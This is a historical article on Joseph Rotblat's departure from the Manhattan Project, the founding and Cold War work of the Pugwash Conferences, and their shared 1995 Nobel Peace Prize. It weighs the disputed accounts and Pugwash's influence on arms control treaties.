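# Joseph Rotblat, the Pugwash Conferences and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize

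## From the Manhattan Project to the first Pugwash conference, 1944 to 1957

Joseph Rotblat (1908–2005) was a Polish-born British physicist who worked on the first atomic bomb, left the project before the first test, and campaigned against nuclear weapons for the rest of his life. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs ("Pugwash") are private international meetings on weapons and war, named after the Canadian village where they began in 1957. Rotblat and Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize equally, as John Holdren notes in *Retrospective*, an obituary of Rotblat in the journal Science.

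### Joining the bomb project

In early 1939, Rotblat's experiments in Warsaw showed that a uranium atom releases neutrons when it splits. Those neutrons can split more atoms, and he calculated that the resulting chain reaction could release a huge amount of energy in less than a microsecond, causing an explosion. In the National Security Archive's 1998 *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he tried to push the idea out of his mind because he did not think making weapons was a scientist's job. In a 1985 essay quoted by The Independent, he compared himself to a person ignoring "the first symptoms of a fatal disease".

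That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He went back to Poland in August to fetch his wife, Tola, but she was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors would not let her travel. His biographer Andrew Brown writes in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (2025) that Rotblat returned alone, on the last train through Berlin before the Germans attacked Poland. He never saw Tola again. The Nazis murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp.

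During the same visit, Rotblat showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, and asked whether he should work on a bomb. Wertenstein could find nothing wrong with the physics. He declined to advise on the moral question but said he would not do such work himself. Rotblat described the conversation in a 1989 interview with the historian Martin Sherwin, available online as the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*.

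The fall of Poland convinced Rotblat to work on the bomb. He reasoned that if Hitler got one, the only way to stop him from using it would be to have one too and threaten to retaliate, a policy known as nuclear deterrence. This allowed Rotblat to tell himself that he was building a weapon so that nobody would use it. A reviewer in Physics World notes how critical he later was of this argument in the 1985 essay.

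Rotblat began experiments in Liverpool in late 1939. Britain later pooled its work with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, under terms Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in Quebec in August 1943. Members of the British team had to be British subjects. Rotblat refused to change his nationality because he planned to go home after the war and help rebuild Polish science, so his colleagues left without him. About two weeks later, Chadwick sent word that General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, had made an exception, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*. Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, as a Polish citizen.

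### Leaving Los Alamos

Rotblat gave his reasons for leaving the Manhattan Project in "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A long extract is online under the title *Rotblat Account*.

In March 1944, Groves came to dinner at the Chadwicks' home, where Rotblat was lodging. Groves said, in Rotblat's paraphrase, that the real purpose of making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had no illusions about Stalin, who had made a pact with Hitler and helped divide Poland. But he felt the remark betrayed an ally, because thousands of Russians were dying every day on the Eastern Front and he had believed the bomb was meant to prevent a Nazi victory.

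Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr added to Rotblat's unease. Rotblat owned a radio that could pick up the BBC, and Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning for the news. Sometimes Bohr stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he foresaw between East and West. Rotblat had not thought about the postwar world in those terms before.

Meanwhile, the original reason for the work was weakening. Rotblat saw that the bomb was still not ready despite all the labour and money the Americans were putting in, and concluded that the Germans would not build one first. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked Chadwick for permission to leave.

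Chadwick reported that the intelligence chief at Los Alamos had shown him a thick dossier accusing Rotblat of being a spy. According to the dossier, Rotblat had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in Santa Fe, for reasons he called purely altruistic. Chadwick had approved the visits, but they broke a security regulation. Because the agents had dated the conversations they reported, Rotblat could show that those conversations had never happened. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but forbade Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, as a cover story. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

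Nobody else left, although many scientists at Los Alamos had joined out of the same fear of a German bomb. Rotblat gathered three explanations from conversations before his resignation and long after it. The most common was that people were curious whether the theory was right and put off any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others accepted that the bomb might save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly, and meant to deal with the future after the war. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped when the German threat ended, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone.

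Rotblat wrote that all of these people had a social conscience, but that they were a minority. Most of their colleagues, he said, had no moral scruples about the work and left it to others to decide how to use it. This harsh judgement of several hundred people rests on one man's impressions. Rotblat also questioned himself, writing that he was not an absolute pacifist and could not guarantee that he would act differently if a similar situation arose.

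### What is in dispute

The essay came out forty years after the events, and historians have questioned it since. Rotblat gave them some reason to, writing that he had left out personal elements and that "their exclusion does not mean that they are unimportant". The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes this caveat in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), a blog post about a public session at which Brown had presented his biography of Rotblat.

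According to Wellerstein, Brown argued that Rotblat was pushed to leave. Groves had reluctantly let some French scientists work on the project in Canada, and after the liberation of France they wanted to go to Paris to see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. This caused a row between London and Washington. On Brown's account, Chadwick could calm the dispute by removing everyone who was not British from the British delegation, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

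The French row may have come too late to explain Rotblat's departure. Rotblat told Sherwin that Chadwick brought him the intelligence about Germany in October 1944 and that he decided to leave straight afterwards. Wellerstein places the row in December. If both are right, Rotblat decided to leave before Chadwick had this motive for getting rid of him, and the row explains at most why nobody tried very hard to keep him. Rotblat also recalled in the Nuclear Museum interview that Chadwick was unhappy about his request to leave and expected it to cause trouble with the Americans, which is hard to reconcile with Chadwick pushing him out.

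The October date is doubtful. Sherwin questioned it immediately because the clear evidence came later that year, from Alsos, an American intelligence mission sent to find out how far the Germans had got. Rotblat insisted on October and said that Chadwick had earlier information. But his memory for dates was not perfect. He recalled reaching Los Alamos in January 1944, whereas Groves's appointment book records Rotblat in Washington on 25 February, apparently on his way there. Robert Norris, Groves's biographer, pointed out the entry in a comment under Wellerstein's post.

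Brown's own short 2025 account is milder than the argument Wellerstein reported. He calls the circumstances "far more complicated than the moralistic account" that Rotblat published, "but no less noble", and does not say in it that anyone forced Rotblat out. But he shows that Chadwick saw advantages in having Rotblat back in Liverpool, where nobody else had as much experience with the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. Most likely, Rotblat wanted to go and it suited Chadwick to let him.

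Norris also asked why Rotblat did not leave in April 1944 if Groves's remark had shocked him so much. Groves visited Los Alamos twice in March, and Norris thinks the dinner took place during the second visit, at the end of the month. Rotblat then stayed for about eight months. Shortly before his death, he told a contributor to The New York Review of Books by e-mail that the remark had shocked him but that the news about Germany made him leave. Accounts in which Groves's words drive him out of Los Alamos therefore overstate the remark's part in his decision.

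Rotblat is the only source for Groves's remark, and his account of it changed. In his 1985 version, Groves said that the bomb's "real purpose" was to subdue the Soviets; in 1989, Rotblat remembered him describing this as one purpose among others. The substance of the remark is believable, because Groves testified at J. Robert Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954 that from about two weeks after he took charge of the project, he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Brown has suggested that Groves may have made the remark to test Rotblat's loyalty.

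Martin Underwood (2013), in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive*, raises further doubts by reporting that Rotblat's papers are inconsistent with some parts of his account. For example, Rotblat wrote that he had packed all his documents from Los Alamos in a box, that it vanished from a train between Washington and New York, and that he never got it back. Yet the Churchill Archives Centre in Cambridge holds many of his personal papers from Los Alamos. This undermines his reliability on details more than it undermines his account of his motives.

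Holdren and many others repeat the claim that Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. No second case has come to light, and the claim is probably fair, but it covers only people who joined and then left. Other physicists, among them Max Born and Lise Meitner, refused from the start, as Patrick Marnham points out in *Shadow of the Bomb*, a review of Brown's book. Rotblat left under a cover story about his family and did not publish the real one until 1985. A second case could have gone unrecorded if another scientist went home for "personal reasons" under similar orders and never wrote about it.

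### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto

Rotblat stayed in nuclear physics at first. He returned to Liverpool, where he ran research and helped plan a large new accelerator. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and move into medicine. In 1950 he joined the medical college of St Bartholomew's Hospital in London, where he studied the effects of radiation on living things.

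Rotblat was already campaigning in 1946, when he helped to found the Atomic Scientists Association, a British group that sent an exhibition about nuclear energy round the country by train. The association was never very effective. Once the government had decided to build a British bomb, the association's vice-presidents, some of them close to the establishment, blocked antinuclear statements. Rotblat (2001), in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, recalls that he and Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had concluded by then that Western scientists needed to talk to Soviet ones. That was impossible under Stalin, but after he died in March 1953 the two men began to plan a conference. By 1955 they had an agenda but no means of holding the meeting.

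The push for the first Pugwash conference came from the philosopher Bertrand Russell and began with a bomb test. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and radioactive dust fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, and its crew of 23. The BBC invited Rotblat to explain the new weapon on television, and he became friends with Russell, who was on the same programme. Some months later Rotblat met a Japanese scientist who had analysed the dust. Brown writes that about 60% of it was radioactive isotopes of rare-earth elements, which form when heavy atoms split.

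People understood the hydrogen bomb as a two-stage device, in which a fission explosion (splitting heavy atoms) sets off fusion (joining light ones). Rotblat saw that so much fission debris pointed to a third stage, in which neutrons from the fusion split a mass of uranium. Such a bomb was much more powerful than he had told the television audience and produced far more fallout, a fact that the American authorities were trying to conceal. He published this conclusion in 1955 despite official opposition. The British government worried that Washington would take it for a leak by a former Manhattan Project physicist, although he had used no inside information.

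He had already told Russell, who grew more and more alarmed. On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", which McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* ranks as the most celebrated of his many broadcasts. He received many letters of support. Russell decided to ask eminent scientists around the world to sign a joint warning, and wrote first to Albert Einstein, who told him to draft the text and send it to him to sign.

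On 18 April 1955 Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the captain announced that Einstein had died. Russell had not yet received an answer and feared that the plan would collapse. At his hotel in Paris he found a letter with Einstein's signature.

The finished text became known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. Its eleven signatories were Born, Percy Bridgman, Einstein, Leopold Infeld, Joliot-Curie, Hermann Muller, Linus Pauling, Cecil Powell, Rotblat, Russell and Hideki Yukawa. All but Infeld and Rotblat held Nobel Prizes. Russell cared even more about political balance and wanted names from both left and right, but he only partly succeeded. No Soviet scientist signed, and Infeld, a Pole, was the only signatory from a communist country. Joliot-Curie was the only declared Communist Party member among the Western laureates who signed.

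Russell presented the Manifesto at Caxton Hall in London on 9 July 1955. He had booked a small room but moved twice to larger ones, and journalists from many countries filled the largest in the building. Rotblat, the only signatory who had worked on the Manhattan Project, chaired the event. Russell had wanted someone beside him who could answer technical questions, and had tracked Rotblat down on holiday in an Irish village whose only telephone was in the police station.

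In the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, the signatories wrote as members of the human species, whose survival they thought was in doubt, and asked readers to set aside their feelings about communism while considering the argument. They wanted to end war itself, not only nuclear weapons, but they made a smaller practical request, which was for scientists to hold a conference to discuss how to avert the danger.

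### The meeting at Pugwash, July 1957

Within days Russell received a letter from Cyrus Eaton, a businessman in Ohio, who offered to pay for the conference anonymously and to host it at his seaside house in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where he was born. The organisers did not take him very seriously. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, was keen to have the meeting in New Delhi, and the organisers had sent out invitations for December 1956. Russell called it off after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. By the time things had calmed down, the Indian support was gone. The organisers cabled Eaton to ask whether his offer still stood, and it did.

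In July 1957, 22 scientists arrived in the village from ten countries: Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States. The agenda was the one that Rotblat and Rabinowitch had drawn up earlier, and it had three items:

- the hazards of nuclear energy in war and peace
- the international control of nuclear energy
- the responsibility of scientists, and collaboration between countries

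Nobody had planned a series of conferences. Western scientists disagreed among themselves about most of the issues, and the organisers feared that a confrontation with Soviet colleagues would make things worse. Rotblat thought the meeting would more likely than not break up in disagreement. Instead, the participants broadly agreed on the main points.

Rotblat thought this happened because the participants were scientists. About 70% were physicists, and some had worked on the Manhattan Project. They knew each other personally or from each other's papers, trusted each other's integrity, and could extend that trust to largely political questions. He thought scientific training teaches people to approach problems without prejudice and respect the facts, but he did not claim that scientists are better people.

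His explanation has some merit, but he was an organiser looking back after more than forty years, and he doesn't consider who attended. People who accept an invitation to a conference that grew out of the Manifesto probably already agree that nuclear war is the main danger. It is also easier to agree on the hazards of radiation than on how many missiles each side may keep.

### The working rules

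The participants voted unanimously to carry on and gave the job to a continuing committee of five: Russell, Powell and Rotblat from Britain, Rabinowitch from the United States and Dmitri Skobeltzyn from the Soviet Union. They kept the name Pugwash, which British children knew as the name of a cartoon pirate, although critics found it too comical to take seriously.

The Pugwash meetings had no written constitution and were held together by a handful of customs. Participants came in a personal capacity, speaking for themselves and not for any government or employer. The sessions were private, especially the small ones, with no journalists in the room. Unlike a diplomat at an official negotiation, who has instructions and a position to defend, a physicist at Pugwash could try out an idea and drop it the next morning without committing anybody.

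Such meetings are now called Track II dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between well-connected people from rival countries, alongside or in place of official diplomacy. The term "well-connected" is awkward for the Soviet participants, because Soviet scientists could not travel freely and the Soviet Academy of Sciences used its influence to make sure that its best people took part. Rotblat wrote in *The Early Days of Pugwash* that they spoke their minds whatever the official line was and had influence with Soviet decision-makers. Pugwash needed both, because a participant who spoke freely but had no access at home would have been of little use, and one who only repeated his government's position would have added nothing to the official talks.

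The founders still had to decide what kind of meeting to hold. Rotblat and Rabinowitch sketched three types and sent a questionnaire to American and British scientists. Type A would be a large meeting on general problems that issued resolutions to the world. Type B would be smaller, and scientists would use it to clarify their own thinking and study the social effects of science. Type C would be smaller still, and would take up immediate political problems and try to influence governments. Few scientists answered the questionnaire. Hardly any of those who did wanted Type A, and the rest divided about equally between Types B and C.

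The committee discussed this in London in December 1957, with Russell in the chair. Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, was not a member but attended and argued loudly for the small political meetings. Rabinowitch wanted the reflective ones. After two days of heated debate, the committee decided to hold both kinds at different times, and to hold public meetings only rarely.

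For the next few years Pugwash held about two conferences a year, alternating between reflective and political meetings. Later the reflective meetings became the annual conference, and the political ones became small workshops on single topics, as many as ten a year. In Vienna in September 1958, nearly 10,000 people came to one of Pugwash's rare public meetings to hear Russell and nine others speak. Pugwash issued the Vienna Declaration there, a statement of its principles and aims that thousands of scientists later endorsed.

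## What Pugwash did in the Cold War and why it won the prize, 1957 to 1995

Pugwash could not decide anything, so its influence depended on the participants, many of whom advised their governments. A physicist could hear what colleagues from the other side objected to in an idea, then report the outcome of the discussion to officials at home. If the officials liked the idea, it might come up in formal negotiations. *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), a history of Pugwash by two insiders, quotes Rotblat as writing that the meetings were "never intended to be a purely academic exercise".

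Some officials found this useful. The American physicist Frank von Hippel explains in *Arms Control Physics* (1989) that government agencies are often reluctant to explore new ideas because they fear limiting their options. Officials who wanted progress on arms control therefore looked to independent scientists to explore technical questions before the government's own experts did.

Historians have trouble tracing Pugwash's influence because the meetings were private and many of the government papers are still classified. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, think Pugwash arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may also have influenced policy directly.

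### Sealed boxes for a test ban

Historians particularly associate Pugwash with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, according to the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, which summarised a review of their work. The treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, but the Pugwash proposal that is easiest to trace through the negotiations was about underground tests.

Other countries could detect tests in the air or the sea from a distance, but a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. In 1958 British, American and Soviet scientists met in Geneva and agreed on a system of monitoring stations. The United States then produced new evidence that the system would need more stations, and suggested that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. The Soviet side reacted with suspicion. The United States also wanted inspectors to visit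 the sites of tremors that might have been tests, and the Soviet Union feared they would be spies.

At the tenth Pugwash conference, in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way round this problem, using unmanned seismic stations with sealed recording instruments, soon called "black boxes". The countries would place the stations in earthquake zones, under some form of international supervision. With instruments close to the source, analysts could recognise more tremors as earthquakes, leaving fewer for inspectors to visit.

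The idea reached both leaders within weeks. Nikita Khrushchev brought up automatic stations in a secret letter to John F. Kennedy on 28 September. Kennedy discussed it the next day with two former ambassadors to Moscow and mentioned Pugwash, according to the transcript by Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues, *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. One of the ambassadors, Charles Bohlen, pointed out the scheme's weakness, which was that no instrument reading could distinguish certain natural events from a nuclear explosion, so somebody would still have to go and look.

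Kennedy took the same position in his reply, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. He called the Pugwash suggestions interesting and worth developing, but he wanted more than two or three stations, along with a modest number of inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, gave a similar answer in the House of Commons that November (Hansard, 1962).

It is unclear whose idea the boxes were. In his first reply, Kennedy singled out two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. In December Khrushchev called the scheme a British proposal that the United States had accepted. Kennedy objected in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, dated 28 December, that he had heard of it as a Soviet proposal. He added that the American signatories had spoken only as individuals, and that none of them was a seismologist or had discussed the matter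 with responsible officials. The scientists had been free to sign because Pugwash participants came in a personal capacity, but the same rule allowed Kennedy to ignore their signatures.

The two leaders nevertheless bargained over the details. Khrushchev had offered three sites in the Soviet Union. Kennedy complained that all three lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, so stations there would help to detect tremors but do little to identify them. On 7 January 1963 Khrushchev agreed to move two of the stations, but he would allow only two or three inspections a year, a figure Moscow had already suggested before the London conference. The Americans had lowered their demand from 12–20 inspections to 8–10, and later lowered it to seven. In March The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* (1963) reported deadlock, with the Soviets offering three inspections and the Americans asking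 for seven.

In August the three governments settled for a treaty that left underground tests legal and included no black boxes. Most experts still thought seismology was not good enough to police an underground ban, as Richards and Zavales recall in a history of test monitoring.

On the day Pugwash won the Nobel Prize, the Los Angeles Times article *Anti-Nuclear Scientists Win Nobel for Peace* (1995) credited a joint proposal on seismic monitoring with easing the talks that led to a partial test ban. The letters of 1962 only weakly support this. By that autumn, Kennedy already thought the two sides agreed in their approach to tests in the air, in space and under water. They still disagreed over Khrushchev's wish to attach a five-year halt to underground testing. The monitoring proposal may have kept the talks going, but it was meant to solve the problem of underground testing, which the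 negotiators gave up on.

Pugwash's work on fallout gives it a better claim to have contributed to the treaty. Kraft and colleagues describe Pugwash as a key early forum where scientists discussed the health risks of radiation, and public fear of fallout was one of the main reasons to stop testing in the atmosphere. Pugwash's influence here was on opinion, and nobody can say how large it was.

The idea of monitoring stations returned in 1986, when the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed to set up seismic stations around the main Soviet and American test sites. Within two months, American seismologists were recording in Kazakhstan. This was not a Pugwash project. Von Hippel, who helped arrange it, thinks it had a large political effect because it showed that the Soviet government would accept monitoring on its own soil.

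### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

The evidence for direct influence is stronger for anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which are meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s some American scientists came to think that these defensive weapons would make nuclear war more likely.

They argued first that defences would feed the arms race, because the other side's cheapest response is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them. They also argued that in a crisis, a country with defences gains by striking first, because it then has to stop only the few missiles its enemy has left. If both countries know this, each has a reason to attack before the other does.

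Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist who wrote *Unarmed Forces*, the standard work on Soviet participation in Pugwash, notes in *Article Review Forum No. 852* (2019) that Soviet scientists did not at first accept the logic of nuclear deterrence behind this. It meant leaving their own cities open to attack so that neither side would dare to start a war. Their American colleagues had to work hard to persuade them.

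*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), a case study posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks Evangelista's account step by step. There is good evidence that minds changed. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical of the American view. Later that year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who had met him before and after attributed the change to informal meetings in between. Much of the persuading happened outside the main conferences, but Pugwash was the reason the scientists knew each other well enough to hold these smaller meetings.

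It is unclear whether the scientists persuaded their government. Von Hippel, who was not involved in the talks of the 1960s, writes that two senior Soviet physicists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, helped to persuade it. Soviet participants had access to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders, and the leadership took notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about missile defence at a Pugwash conference in 1967. But there is very little evidence that scientists put the case to the leaders directly, though this may only reflect how secretive Soviet decision-making was.

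In 1972 the two governments signed the ABM Treaty, which limited each to two defensive sites and ruled out a defence of the whole country. There are other explanations for Moscow's decision:

- American officials made the same arguments before and during the negotiations, so Soviet leaders would have heard them anyway.
- Brezhnev wanted an arms control agreement of some kind to improve relations with Washington.
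- Soviet leaders may have concluded that missile defence would not work, in which case they gave up almost nothing.

Evangelista thinks none of these was decisive, but the case study gives about equal odds that Soviet leaders had already lost faith in the technology or that they still had hopes for it and needed the scientists' warnings to give it up. It nonetheless counts the treaty as a big win for Track II dialogue, which seems too generous given its own roughly even odds that the scientists made no difference. In a reply to a reader, its author wrote more carefully that the Pugwash discussions were probably needed to make Moscow keen on strict limits, but that the treaty might have come about without them.

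In September 1972 Millionshchikov, who by then led the Soviet Pugwash group, made a much bolder claim in an assessment of Pugwash's first fifteen years. According to slides hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, he traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the test ban, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ABM Treaty. Evangelista, who found the report in a Moscow archive, values it highly but says Millionshchikov wrote it to justify further government support. That gave Millionshchikov a reason to overstate Pugwash's results.

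Pugwash contacts sometimes passed messages between governments as well as discussing ideas. At a meeting in Paris in June 1967, scientists from France, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out a formula to stop the Vietnam War from escalating. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and Washington and Hanoi could exchange messages through them and Henry Kissinger. The war went on until 1975, but Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary in 1967, later credited these contacts with preparing the ground for peace talks. He also became a regular at Pugwash.

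In the 1980s a group of West Europeans used a series of Pugwash workshops to develop the idea of "non-offensive defence", under which armies in Europe would first get rid of the weapons best suited to attack. They presented it to Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers in Moscow in February 1987. In late 1988 Gorbachev decided to withdraw 5,000 tanks from Soviet forces in Eastern Europe, about half of those there. Von Hippel, who had written to Gorbachev about the idea with three of the group, thinks it probably helped him reach the decision.

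### Propaganda and intelligence

Pugwash's Western critics thought it helped Moscow influence the West, rather than the reverse. The staff of the US Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee published an analysis of the conferences in 1961. The harshest critics called Pugwash a Communist front, while others thought Moscow was using sincere Western scientists. Soviet hawks accused Pugwash of serving Western imperialism.

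Some of the Western suspicions were justified. In the early years the Soviet government hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda and tried to direct its delegation, with mixed success. According to Evangelista, at least one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. The Chinese government kept political control of its scientists, and Communist Party control in Czechoslovakia made independent participation impossible. Rotblat acknowledged in a 1998 lecture that a few Soviet participants had obviously come to push the party line, but said most were genuine scientists and behaved like it.

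In *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat explained why the accusation that Pugwash was pro-Soviet persisted. The Soviet Union was behind in the arms race and campaigned for nuclear disarmament while it caught up. Pugwash also wanted disarmament, though for other reasons, so it looked like part of that campaign. Cyrus Eaton, who had paid for the first conference, added to the suspicion because many Americans saw his own anti-war activities as pro-Soviet. The committee cut its ties with him as Pugwash entered its third year.

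Rotblat's best evidence that Pugwash was independent was its refusal of a Soviet invitation. In 1960 the Soviet government was planning a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Alexander Topchiev, the leader of the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. Some committee members were inclined to accept. Rotblat argued that the congress was obvious propaganda and that attending would discredit Pugwash in the West, and his view prevailed. Afterwards Topchiev took him aside and thanked him warmly for opposing the proposal. Topchiev was a Communist Party member, but he knew that Pugwash would be useless as a channel to the West if people there didn't trust it.

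This is Rotblat's own account, given about forty years later. The decision to stay away from Moscow shows that the Soviet government could not simply give Pugwash orders, though Soviet participants may still not have been free to say what they liked.

Rotblat also wrote that Western governments later decided Pugwash was genuine and tried to use it for their own purposes. Evangelista's work supports the point that pressure came from both sides. At times the American participants kept in close touch with the White House, partly to show their foreign colleagues that they had access. In the early 1960s the State Department barred members of an official arms control advisory board from pursuing separate talks with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

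Neither government would have bothered with a meeting that had no connection to power, and a scientist with such connections could never be fully independent. Evangelista thinks even the KGB agent could have reported on the meetings directly to the top leadership, which would have given American arguments about missile defence another way to reach the Kremlin. Kraft and Sachse, whom Christiansen and Simonen quote, argue that the founders knew science could not stand above politics, but found the ideal useful because it gave people from hostile countries a reason to meet and begin to trust each other.

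### The 1995 prize

The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1995) announced on 13 October that Rotblat and Pugwash would share the Peace Prize equally. It cited their efforts to make nuclear weapons less important in world affairs and eventually to abolish them. According to British Pugwash (2025), this was the first time an individual and an organisation had shared the prize.

The committee noted that fifty years had passed since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and forty since the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. France and China were still testing nuclear weapons. The committee's chairman, Francis Sejersted, condemned both countries and told reporters in Oslo that the prize was partly "a sort of protest against testing of nuclear weapons". Rotblat, speaking in London, said he saw the prize as an honour for a small group of scientists who had worked for forty years to save the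 world, "often against the world's wish".

Sejersted explained the committee's reasoning in his December speech, published as *Award ceremony speech*. Alfred Nobel had made his fortune from dynamite and had entertained the idea that terrible weapons would keep the peace. But Sejersted said that Nobel's will refers to disarmament and fraternity and does not mention deterrence. He saw a parallel with Rotblat, who had joined the bomb project because he believed in deterrence and later rejected it.

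For Sejersted, Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos also showed that people need not build a weapon just because they know it is possible. One resignation is weak evidence for this, since the project succeeded without him. But it led to Sejersted's main point about science, that researchers have a duty to work against the harm done by earlier discoveries and a duty to assess the consequences of new ones in advance. The campaign against missile defence comes closest to the second duty, because the scientists raised their objections eight years before the treaty, when neither country had a nationwide system.

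Sejersted said cautiously that Pugwash "probably played a not insignificant part" in the processes leading to the test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the 1972 agreements on strategic arms and biological weapons. His claim about the test ban is defensible if it refers to the long argument about fallout, but the black boxes do little to support it. Missile defence is a better example of Pugwash's influence. Sejersted did not name the ABM Treaty, but it came out of the same negotiations as the strategic arms agreement, and the evidence supports "probably" but little more. The case for Pugwash's influence on the non-proliferation and biological weapons treaties rests more on statements by its own members, such as Millionshchikov's list. The citation did not depend on any of these claims, because the committee gave the prize for efforts.

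The physicist John Holdren, who chaired the Pugwash executive committee, gave the organisation's Nobel lecture, and Peace Magazine published an abridged version as *Arms limitation and peace building in the post-cold-war world* (1996). He thought that hawks and doves both underestimated how much luck had helped the world survive the Cold War. He described six remaining dangers: the tens of thousands of weapons still deployed, a revival of Cold War thinking that could stop further cuts, the spread of weapons to more countries, the stocks of surplus warheads and their materials, local wars, and the poverty and environmental damage that feed conflict. He proposed reducing the first danger by taking all nuclear weapons off alert, for example by storing the warheads away from the missiles, so that nobody could launch one without a delay of hours or days. He argued that a country whose weapons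 could survive an attack would still be able to retaliate, and that the risk of an accidental nuclear war would almost disappear.

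## Rotblat's Nobel lecture and the oath for scientists, 1995 to today

Rotblat gave his Nobel lecture in Oslo on 10 December 1995. He called it "Remember Your Humanity", after a line in the Russell-Einstein Manifesto. The Canadian Pugwash Group has put the text online as Rotblat's *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (1995). He appealed to the nuclear powers, to scientists and to citizens of all countries. In his appeal to scientists, he proposed a Hippocratic oath, a voluntary pledge of ethical conduct like the one doctors take, and he campaigned for it for years afterwards.

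### The appeal to the nuclear powers

In 1995 the United States and Russia were each dismantling about 2,000 warheads a year. Rotblat calculated that at this rate every nuclear warhead could be gone in little over ten years. But START II, an arms reduction treaty the two governments had signed but not yet ratified, would leave some 15,000 warheads, active and in reserve. With an average yield of 20 Hiroshima bombs each, they would have the combined yield of 300,000 Hiroshima bombs.

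The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) that nine countries had 12,187 warheads in January 2026, and it expects the total to start rising in the coming years. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In May, the third Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in a row ended without an agreed document.

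Rotblat blamed the slow progress on nuclear deterrence, which the American government had just reaffirmed as its policy. He said people were told during the Cold War that nuclear weapons had prevented a world war, and were now told that they prevented wars of every kind. He answered with a joke from his boyhood about two wise men arguing over whose ancestors were more advanced. One says that his countrymen have dug up an old wire, so their ancestors must have had the telegraph. The other says that his countrymen dug much deeper and found nothing, so their ancestors must have had wireless.

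The joke's logic applies to both sides, since the absence of a world war proves neither that deterrence worked nor that the world would have been safe without it. Rotblat also pointed out that tens of millions of people had died in wars since 1945, and that nuclear states had lost two of those wars. This refutes the claim that nuclear weapons prevent all wars, but not the narrower claim that they keep the great powers from fighting each other. The Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which he called the most terrifying moment of his life, was better evidence for his case because it showed that nuclear weapons could nearly cause a world war.

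Rotblat's best argument was that if the strongest and least threatened countries say they need nuclear weapons for their security, they cannot convincingly tell a weak country with dangerous neighbours that it should not have them too.

Rotblat accepted that while nuclear weapons existed, their one function was to deter a nuclear attack. So he asked the nuclear states to begin with a treaty promising never to use them first. That would open the way to gradual cuts on all sides and then to a convention banning possession. A Pugwash study had already suggested ways to verify such a ban. He saw no reason to delay negotiations, since entering them would not commit the states to anything.

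### Withholding their skills

Rotblat told his fellow scientists that many of them still believed that "science is neutral" and has nothing to do with politics. He thought these ideas belonged to an ivory tower that the Hiroshima bomb had demolished. He said that governments had decided to build the arsenals, but scientists on both sides had kept the arms race going. He quoted Lord Zuckerman, long the British government's chief scientific adviser, who thought that technicians in the laboratory, rather than commanders in the field, drove the arms race.

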